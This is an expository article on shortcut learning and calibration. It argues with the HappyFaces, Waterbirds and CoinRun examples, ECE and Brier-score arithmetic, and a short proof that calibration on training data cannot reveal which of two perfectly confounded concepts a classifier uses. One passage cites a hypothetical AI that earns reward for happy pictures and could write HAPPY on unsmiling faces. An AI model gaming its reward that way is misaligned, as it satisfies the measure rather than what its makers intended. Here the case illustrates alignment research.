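# Why calibration on the training distribution cannot show which of two perfectly confounded concepts a classifier learned

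## Two concepts that fit the same training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn their sorting rule from examples. Developers label each example with the right answer, then run a training procedure that adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. If two different properties of the inputs agree on every example, a rule based on either property fits the examples perfectly, so the fit doesn't show which rule the network learned.

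Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Such a classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the cases to which it gives 0.9 turn out as predicted. When two properties always agree in the training data, a classifier that follows one can have exactly the same calibration on that data as a classifier that follows the other. Calibration then cannot show which property a classifier follows, though good calibration is easily taken as a sign that it has learned its task.

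### Training data and held-out data

An input, written x, is whatever the classifier receives, such as a grid of pixel values for an image classifier. A label, written y, is the answer paired with an input in the data. A feature is any property that a program could compute from the input, such as the colour of one pixel or the presence of a smile. Here, a concept is a feature that people have a name for. The intended concept is the one that the makers meant the labels to record. A rival concept is another concept that fits the training labels equally well. The research literature calls it a spurious feature or a shortcut.

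The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. It describes the whole process that produced the data, including who took the pictures, where, and which ones the collectors kept. Its support is the set of inputs that this process can produce. There are finitely many digital images of a fixed size, so for them the support is every image with a probability above zero.

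A network can memorise its training examples, so engineers split the collected data at random, train on one part and keep the other as a held-out test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that both parts come from the same distribution, and that a network that has merely memorised does badly on the part it never saw. The split cannot fix a gap in the distribution itself, because any kind of input that the collection process never produces is missing from both parts.

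SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues report in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in its entailment pairs, in either the training set or the test set. This pattern comes from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences, not from the meaning of entailment, and a random split carries it into both sets. A classifier that treats "cat" as a sign against entailment therefore scores higher on the test set.

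Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules give the same answers on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

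A larger sample does not help, because it fills the support more densely without extending it. For example, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game that researchers use to study game-playing agents. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" were the same instruction on every training level.

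### The HappyFaces images

The main example in what follows is HappyFaces, a set of pictures that the company Aligned AI released as a test for image classifiers. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled part of the data, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face carries the word SAD. A classifier trained on these pictures can get a perfect score by recognizing the expression, or by recognizing the word and ignoring the face.

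A smiling face with SAD written on it forces the two rules apart. The expression reader puts it with the happy pictures and the text reader with the sad ones. Pictures of this kind, on which the two concepts disagree, are cross-type inputs. The labelled data contain none. (The release also includes unlabelled pictures of all four combinations, for methods that try to recover both rules.)

Whether the text reader has made a mistake depends on what its makers wanted. If they wanted a detector of human emotion, the text is a shortcut. If they wanted a program that extracts words from images, the text reader is correct and the expression reader relies on an irrelevant face. The pictures and labels are identical in both cases, so deciding which classifier is wrong requires a statement of purpose from outside the data. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say of the stars and moons that which rule counts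 as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it.

In a second example with the same structure, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine training pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background would both label every picture correctly. A labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier the makers want, but the training data contain none. The paper's method, DivDis, trains several classifiers at once and then obtains labels of that kind to choose among them.

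Aligned AI's interest in such pictures comes from the work of Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart worked well as the definition because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always came with it. Once surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, these features no longer always occurred together, and the old definition would have counted every heart transplant as a death. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to carry a concept over to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they moved to brain death.

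The faces began as a small model of one such failure. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI system that earns reward for happy pictures and later gains the ability to change the writing on them. As long as the word and the expression always agree, a reward based on either one is the same. Once the system can write HAPPY on an unsmiling face, the two rewards differ.

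### Perfect confounding

Write c(x) for the intended concept and s(x) for the rival, each with the value 1 or 0. For the faces, with emotion as the intended concept, c(x) = 1 if the face smiles and s(x) = 1 if the word is HAPPY. The two concepts are perfectly confounded when

s(x) = c(x) for every x in the support of the training distribution.

Equivalently, every cross-type input lies outside the support of the training distribution. The condition is symmetric, so it does not by itself identify the intended concept. It also does not depend on the labels. If an annotator mislabeled one face in ten, word and expression would still agree on every picture.

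Perfect confounding is a property of the distribution, and a finite sample can look confounded even when the distribution is not. If 1% of the inputs the process produces are cross-type, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none. A large enough sample would almost certainly include some, whereas under perfect confounding a sample of any size would contain none.

Asking which concept the classifier learned also makes sense only if there are possible cross-type inputs, on which the two concepts disagree. "Has three sides" and "has three angles" agree on every polygon, so there is no need to ask which of them a triangle detector follows. Word and expression agree only because of how someone assembled the pictures, and anyone could draw a picture in which they disagree.

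"Confounded" has a different meaning in causal statistics, where two variables are confounded when a third factor influences both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, and they separate confounding from selection, where the choice of which cases enter the data creates the link. Perfect confounding as defined above covers either origin, because it requires only that the two values agree.

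### Correlation, prediction and novelty

Much of the research on shortcuts studies imperfect confounding. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, one of the standard datasets, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them on to new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The exceptions are still in the support of the training distribution, and 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule that looked only at the background would get about 240 training images wrong, so its error rate would distinguish it from a rule that correctly identified the birds. Their ordinary networks reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird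 and background. Because all four combinations are in the support, an engineer can detect the reliance on background there by comparing test accuracy across them.

Lee and colleagues deleted the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, keeping only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They named the result Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. A rule that uses only the background makes no errors on this training set. The two datasets differ by a few hundred pictures, but only Waterbirds-CC is perfectly confounded, so results from Waterbirds do not necessarily apply to it.

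A feature that merely helps to predict the label is a still weaker case. In MNLI, a later collection of sentence pairs modelled on SNLI, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. As Ravuru and Srivastava argue in *UNMASK* (2026), that figure describes the data and does not show whether a given network relies on the word. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and tested whether each relied on ten such surface patterns. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, and RoBERTa was unaffected by the cues for contradiction that affected BERT. Both models had the same training data, so its statistics alone could not have revealed this difference.

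Perfect confounding is also different from novelty, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) separately defines two kinds of shift. In the first, attributes that are correlated in training are independent in the test data. In the second, the test data contain values of an attribute that never occurred in training. For a classifier trained on HappyFaces, a photograph of a tractor or a face with a Greek word would be an example of the second kind. A smiling face with the word SAD is an example of the first, because smiling faces and the word SAD are both common in the training set but never appear together.

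*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki et al., 2024) describes this in terms of all possible combinations of the attribute values seen in training. For the faces, two expressions and two words give four combinations, and the labelled data contain two of them. The other two are cross-type, though their expressions and words all appear in training. Conversely, a smiling face with HAPPY in an unfamiliar typeface is new, but both concepts give it the same label.

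Training data that contains every part of an input does not determine the right answer when those parts appear in a new combination. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes this point about world models, which are programs that predict what will happen next in an environment. Predictors that agree throughout the training support may disagree on new combinations, so accuracy on the training distribution does not show which predictor was learned.

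How much a missing combination matters depends on which others are present, and the theory of Mahajan and colleagues shows this with simple arithmetic. They take a version of Waterbirds in which only the waterbirds on land are missing. Each combination becomes four digits, standing for waterbird, landbird, water and land, so that a waterbird on land is (1, 0, 0, 1). The three combinations in the data produce the fourth by addition and subtraction:

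(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

The vector for a waterbird on land equals the vector for a landbird on land, minus the one for a landbird on water, plus the one for a waterbird on water. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if bird and background contribute to the image in a suitably additive way, a model of that form that is exactly right about these three combinations is also right about the fourth. They also prove that such a guarantee extends only to weighted sums whose weights add up to one. Perfect confounding also removes landbirds on water, which leaves only landbirds on land, (1, 0, 1, 0), and waterbirds on water, (0, 1, 0, 1). Any weighted sum of these two vectors has equal first and third digits, so it cannot produce (1, 0, 0, 1), a landbird on water, and the guarantee does not cover that combination.

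### What it means to use a concept

A classifier uses a concept if changing that concept, while holding everything else fixed, including the other concept, would change its output for at least some inputs. This definition gives "the classifier reads the text" a meaning that can be stated without looking inside the network. Veitch and colleagues supply the formal version. For a property Z, let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. A classifier uses Z if it is not counterfactually invariant to Z.

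Practitioners often run informal versions of the test. For example, they replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and check that the program's estimate of the reviewer's mood doesn't change. Ravuru and Srivastava did this systematically. They rewrote sentence pairs to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the logical relation between the sentences, then measured how much the network's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell.

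For the faces, one part of the test changes the word and keeps the expression, and the other changes the expression and keeps the word. Either change turns a training picture into a cross-type picture. The training data fix a classifier's answers only for the two combinations of word and expression they contain, so even a classifier that uses only those two features could label the other two combinations in four ways.

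| Face | Word | In the labelled data | Expression reader | Text reader | "Happy" only if both agree | "Happy" if either is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | Yes | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling | SAD | Yes | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling | SAD | No | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | No | sad | happy | sad | happy |

The classifiers in the last two columns use both concepts, so the answer to "which of the two did it learn?" can be "both". There can also be more than two candidate concepts, though two is the simplest case and already a hard one. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong discusses pictures that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but a program could equally use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments.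 Considering only two readings reflects, in Armstrong's words, "a human judgment of what features are important".

Any comparison that would reveal which concept the classifier uses includes at least one input outside the support of the training distribution. Suppose x is in the support, and x′ differs from it only in the rival concept. Then c(x′) = c(x) = s(x), while s(x′) has the opposite value. So c and s disagree on x′, which makes it a cross-type input and places it outside the support. The same holds if the intended concept changes and the rival stays fixed.

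Statistical substitutes for the comparison have the same problem. Before any rewriting, Ravuru and Srivastava screen their patterns by looking at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label goes against it. If the concepts are perfectly confounded and the labels follow them without error, no such examples exist. Veitch and colleagues, who note that the altered twin of an input never appears in observed data, derive conditions that a classifier invariant to Z must satisfy on ordinary data. Depending on how the data arose, its output must be independent of Z, either across all inputs or among inputs with the same label. In the labelled faces, Z is the word. The expression reader and the text reader both fail the first condition, because their outputs always match the word, and both pass the second, because the word never varies among pictures with the same label.

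## What calibration measures

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. No single forecast could have shown this, because a 45% chance of rain is compatible with either a wet or a dry day.

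### The definition

Suppose a classifier with two labels outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1, the probability it assigns to the label being 1. Draw an input X and its label Y at random from some distribution. The classifier is calibrated on that distribution if

E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every value a that f outputs.

The left-hand side is the average label among the inputs that receive the output a. Labels are 0 or 1, so this average is the fraction of those inputs whose label is 1. For example, among patients to whom a calibrated predictor assigns a 10% risk of heart disease, exactly 10% have it (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, 2022). The average is over everyone with the same output, so the predicted risk may be too high for one group of patients and too low for another. Some researchers therefore also ask for calibration within groups.

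Work on neural networks often uses a version of calibration based on confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. With two labels, an output of 0.1 is a prediction of label 0 with confidence 0.9, so this version pools it with outputs of 0.9, which makes the condition weaker. For example, a face classifier might make half of its 0.9-confidence predictions for "happy", all of them right, and half for "sad", 80% of them right. Overall, 90% of these predictions are right, which matches the confidence, but the confidence is too low for "happy" and too high for "sad".

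### Expected calibration error

Real classifiers rarely meet the definition exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short, most often with the expected calibration error (ECE). A network may give a slightly different output for every picture, which leaves one case per value and no frequency to compare it with. ECE gets around this by sorting the predictions into M bins, usually intervals of equal width. For each bin B_m, acc(B_m) is the fraction of correct predictions and conf(B_m) is the average confidence. With n predictions in total,

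ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in the bin, so that fuller bins count for more.

Take a classifier that makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. It makes the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

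This classifier is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. If all 100 predictions went into a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.79 and the ECE only 0.01, because the two errors nearly cancel.

Błasiok and colleagues give a more extreme case. Two inputs are equally likely, one with label 0 and the other with label 1. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. A predictor that outputs 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second has an exact ECE of 0.499, although its outputs have barely changed and now distinguish the two inputs. With equal-width bins, the measured ECE is 0 if the number of bins is odd, because both outputs fall in the middle bin, and about 0.5 if the number is even. The problem also arises in practice. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better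 calibrated.

### Brier score, log loss and sharpness

Two other scores need no bins, and they also reward a classifier for telling cases apart. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (f(x) − y)² over all predictions. (Brier's original version sums over both labels, which doubles it.) Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. It is also called cross-entropy, and neural networks are most often trained to minimise it. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that if a label is 1 with probability q, the output with the best expected score is q.

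In the example with 100 predictions, each correct prediction at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a correct prediction adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 16.6, so the Brier score is 0.166. The log loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.514.

The Brier score splits into a calibration part and a sharpness part, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. Consider the predictions made with probability p, and let q be the fraction for which the predicted outcome occurs. Their average squared error is

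q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a share w_k of all predictions has probability p_k and observed frequency q_k, then

Brier score = Σ_k w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ_k w_k q_k(1 − q_k).

The first sum is the calibration part, and it is zero when every probability matches its frequency. The second sum is small when the classifier sorts cases into groups that almost always turn out the same way. It equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ_k w_k (q_k − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall frequency, or base rate. For a calibrated classifier q_k equals p_k, so this part shrinks as the predictions move away from the base rate toward 0 or 1. That movement is sharpness. (The literature also calls the two parts reliability and refinement.)

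In the example, the calibration part is 0.0055 and the sharpness part is 0.1605. Replacing 0.9 with 0.85 and 0.6 with 0.70 would remove the calibration part. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that attaching the overall accuracy to every prediction also gives an ECE of zero. The predicted labels are the same in all three rows below.

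| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 cases, 0.6 for 40 | 79% | 0.07 | 0.1660 | 0.514 |
| 0.85 for the 60, 0.70 for the 40 | 79% | 0 | 0.1605 | 0.498 |
| 0.79 for all 100 | 79% | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.514 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the score of a constant forecast as the benchmark that a useful forecast should beat. The original confidences score 0.1660, slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.1659.

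Corrections like the one in the second row are routine. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. This changes the network's confidence but not its predicted labels or internal parameters. An engineer can therefore improve a network's calibration without changing which feature it relies on, even if that feature is the wrong one.

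### The base-rate predictor

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using its input. Suppose that 30% of the pictures in a collection show a smiling face, and a program outputs 0.3 for every picture. The program is calibrated because 30% of the pictures that receive 0.3 show a smile. In general, if f(x) = E[Y] for every x, then f(X) is constant and conditioning on it changes nothing, so E[Y | f(X)] = E[Y] = f(X), which is the definition of calibration. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) and *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) both use this predictor to show that calibration alone does not make a classifier accurate.

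The program is useless for sorting pictures, which raises its Brier score to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, all of it in the sharpness part. A classifier that gave 1 to every smiling face and 0 to every other face would score 0. A low Brier score therefore shows that the predictions carry information about the labels, which a low ECE does not.

A forecaster who ignores the day's weather can still pass a calibration check. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 occasions. On each occasion, a random number represented the current state of the atmosphere, and the outcome varied around that number. An ideal forecaster used the number correctly. A second forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, and two more used it with errors that varied between occasions. The standard check records the probability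 each forecast gave to values below the actual outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they did so almost exactly for all four forecasters.

Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should make the sharpest predictions they can while staying calibrated. Sharpness distinguishes the ideal forecaster from the one who ignored the weather, whose forecasts had twice the variance.

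### What the scores are computed from

ECE, the Brier score and log loss are all calculated from a list of pairs, each containing a prediction and the outcome. An engineer could run a network on a thousand pictures, save the predictions and labels, delete the pictures and still calculate every score described so far. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as an advantage, because most benchmarks already supply both predictions and labels, so their users could report calibration immediately.

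Following the statistician Philip Dawid, Gneiting and colleagues hold as a principle that forecasts should be judged only on pairs of forecasts and observations, "regardless of their origins". This makes it possible to compare a human meteorologist with a computer simulation, even though their methods have little in common.

Calibration scores are computed only from the predicted probabilities and the true labels, so they don't depend on which part of the input produced a prediction. One classifier might output 0.9 for a picture because of the smile, and another might output 0.9 because of the word HAPPY. If the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every picture in the dataset, they get the same scores.

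One measure, the true distance from calibration, depends on more than the pairs. Błasiok and colleagues define it as the smallest average change to a predictor's outputs that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated, which depends on which inputs can receive new outputs. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it can be hard even with the inputs available. But the definition uses inputs only as points where an output could change. It doesn't refer to smiles, words or any other feature, and it averages over the same distribution as the other scores.

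### Calibration and trust

There are good reasons to want a calibrated classifier. Guo and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network is unsure of an obstacle, and that a diagnostic system should hand doubtful cases to a doctor. They also write that good confidence estimates help users trust a network, especially since its decisions are hard to interpret.

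Calibrated probabilities also let people account for some errors being worse than others. Silva Filho and colleagues consider a false alarm that is four times as bad as a missed case. If a case is positive with probability p, raising the alarm has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), and not raising it has an expected loss of p. The two are equal at p = 0.8, so people should raise the alarm only when p is above 0.8. This threshold is correct only if cases given a probability of 0.8 are positive 80% of the time.

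Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that when two models are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful, because its confidence scores help identify its errors. This requires sharpness as well as calibration, meaning that the scores must also vary between answers. If one of these models assigned 0.9 confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help identify which answers were wrong.

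Bihani and Rayz (2024) argue in *The Reliability Paradox* that low calibration error does not show that a language model is reliable in general, because a model can match its confidence to its accuracy while relying on shortcuts. They say that evaluations of language models commonly assume it does.

Calibration justifies a claim about label frequencies under the distribution on which it was measured. If a classifier is calibrated on the HappyFaces training distribution, then 90% of the pictures from that distribution that receive 0.9 for "happy" have that label. Pictures outside the distribution's support don't affect this percentage, so calibration does not constrain the classifier's output for a smiling face with the word SAD.

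Developers can correct for some changes of distribution if they know what form the change takes. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if developers train a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and users then meet four times as many positives as negatives, lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 accounts for the difference. The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, whereas putting the word SAD on smiling faces changes what the inputs within a class look like.

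### Calibration in neural networks and language models

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, with a much more accurate 110-layer network. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the larger network's confidence was far higher than its accuracy. As one large network trained, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on those images rose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

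Language models can become well calibrated without anyone aiming for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text, are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments with models from four families, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters.

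Nakkiran and colleagues trace this to the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its log loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. For predictions made with probability p whose outcome occurs with frequency q, the expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

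(p − q) / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero only when p = q. Nothing in this expression refers to the input. A classifier that reads expressions and one that reads words are under the same pressure to become calibrated, so the fact that training produced good calibration is no evidence that it produced the intended concept.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a similar argument about a weaker form of calibration. They note that even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would be calibrated in this weaker sense.

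Later training often undoes this calibration. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example answers with log loss were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. This additional training did not use a proper scoring rule.

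In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The training that turns a base model into an assistant raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised ECE by 0.13. For the largest Qwen3 model they tested, accuracy rose from 81.4% in the base version to 83.2% in the assistant with its usual chat format, while ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137.

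Base models are poorly calibrated on some tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECE above 0.3 for every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning, mostly from overconfidence. It also reports greater overconfidence after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, but well calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Calibration therefore depends on the answer format, and probably on how confidence is measured, as well as on training.

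Most calibration figures for recent assistants come from third parties. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration score in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested several models from around the same time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, although Gemini was more accurate (83% against 76%) and Claude had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086). The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, and a human tester had the lowest ECE of all.

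## The argument, premise by premise

A classifier trained on the labelled faces might get 95% of held-out pictures right and report 95% confidence in every answer. It could produce these figures whether it had learned to read the expressions or the text. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The intended and rival concepts agree on every input in the support of the training distribution: s(x) = c(x).
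2. Each classifier's output depends on the input only through its concept. The expression reader outputs g(c(x)) for some rule g that turns a concept's value into a probability, and the text reader likewise applies some rule to s(x).
3. The score depends only on inputs from the training distribution, the classifier's outputs on those inputs, and their labels.

When both classifiers apply the same rule g, they are matched classifiers.

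### What each premise requires

Premise 1 is that the two concepts are perfectly confounded on the training distribution. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a correlation of exactly 1 between them. For features with the values 0 and 1, this means that the features always agree. A correlation of 1 puts every pair of values on a rising straight line, and the only such line through two of the four possible pairs goes through (0, 0) and (1, 1).

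*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) allows any number of concepts and uses training images with four. Each image is a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle, and any one tile is enough to work out the label. The argument applies to each pair of tiles, so four matched classifiers, one per tile, would all get the same score.

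Under premise 2, g consists of two numbers, because a concept has only two values. A text reader with g(1) = 0.95 and g(0) = 0.05 gives "happy" a probability of 0.95 for every picture with the word HAPPY and 0.05 for every picture with SAD, whatever the typeface, lighting or face. The outputs of real networks vary more than this, and may give "happy" a higher probability for a broad grin than for a faint smile.

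Premise 3 covers scores computed from triples (x, f(x), y) as well as the usual pairs (f(x), y), so the argument also applies to the true distance from calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show how much less precisely that distance can be measured without the input x. Their interval calibration error, which needs only pairs, lies between the true distance and its square root, so a value of 0.1 is compatible with any true distance from about 0.01 to 0.1. They prove that no measure based on pairs can do fundamentally better.

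Under this premise, a score may not use the classifier's output on an altered picture or anything from inside the network. This excludes the heat maps that Lee and colleagues sometimes use to choose between classifiers, because a map of the image regions that influenced each answer cannot be computed from the triples alone.

### The proof

Let f_c(x) = g(c(x)) and f_s(x) = g(s(x)) be matched classifiers. For every x in the support, c(x) = s(x), and therefore

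f_c(x) = g(c(x)) = g(s(x)) = f_s(x).

The two classifiers are the same function on the support. If we draw n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from the training distribution, every xᵢ is in the support, so the list of triples (xᵢ, f(xᵢ), yᵢ) is the same for both classifiers. By premise 3, the score is calculated from this list alone, so it is also the same for both.

If the text reader gets 53 of 1,000 held-out pictures wrong, the matched expression reader gets the same 53 wrong, with the same confidence each time. Their results still match however many pictures the evaluator uses, even if the evaluator collects new ones from the original source.

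The proof holds whatever the calculation does with the list. ECE gives the same value for both classifiers under any choice of bins. A measure that places its bins at random gives both classifiers the same value if it uses the same random numbers for each, and the same distribution of values otherwise. The proof also assumes nothing about the labels except that they are the same for both classifiers.

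A theorem by Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, gives a statistical counterpart. Suppose that one of two known functions produced n observations, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and that the root-mean-square difference between the functions over the training inputs is at most ε. Someone looks at the data and guesses which function it was. Whatever method they use, for at least one of the two functions their probability of guessing correctly is at most

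Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε is 1% of σ, the limit is 0.69 with 10,000 observations and practically 1 with a million. If ε is zero, the limit is Φ(0) = 1/2 for every n, which is no better than tossing a coin. Aguilar and colleagues point out that choosing by training loss, held-out loss or cross-validation is a special case of such guessing.

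Their theorem is about which function produced the data, but the question here is which concept a trained classifier follows. To answer it, an evaluator has the classifier's outputs as well as the data. Under the three premises, the outputs don't help because matched classifiers give the same ones.

Aguilar and colleagues also show that two such functions can differ greatly outside the training range. They trained two networks of the same design to reproduce a sine wave between −π and π. One received x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% on the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. The second network had a large advantage because one of its inputs was already the answer, but this couldn't be seen from the error on the training range.

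Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. It gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which such predictors behaved very differently in use. Equally strong performance usually means similar averages, so those predictors may have differed on individual held-out cases, whereas matched classifiers agree on all of them.

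Teney and colleagues start with all the models that a network design allows. They take the largest set whose members have low error on training and validation data but almost always disagree with each other on data from outside the training distribution, and define the degree of underspecification as that set's share of all the models. They conclude that, without further assumptions, validation data from the training distribution cannot show which model will do best outside it.

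### Classifiers with different calibration

Two classifiers that follow perfectly confounded concepts need not be equally well calibrated. The proof covers only matched classifiers, and two trained networks may use different rules g.

Suppose that 5% of the labels are random errors. An expression reader assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label its concept indicates, and a text reader assigns 0.99. Both are right 95% of the time. The expression reader has an ECE of 0, while the text reader is overconfident and has an ECE of 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04. Their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.0491. By these figures, the expression reader is better calibrated.

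The engineer would be wrong to take good calibration as a sign that a classifier reads expressions. If a text reader used 0.95 and an expression reader 0.99, the figures would swap. The comparison shows which g each classifier uses. Either concept can be combined with any g, and for each g the two resulting classifiers are the same function on the support. Both readers can therefore reach the same scores, so a score gives no information about which concept a classifier learned.

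Bayes' rule shows what this last claim assumes. It gives the odds between the two concepts after someone has seen the score:

P(text | score) / P(expression | score) = [P(text) / P(expression)] × [P(score | text) / P(score | expression)].

If training is equally likely to produce any given g whichever concept the classifier learned, the last factor is 1. Someone who thought, before seeing the score, that the classifier was three times as likely to read text as to read expressions should still think so afterwards.

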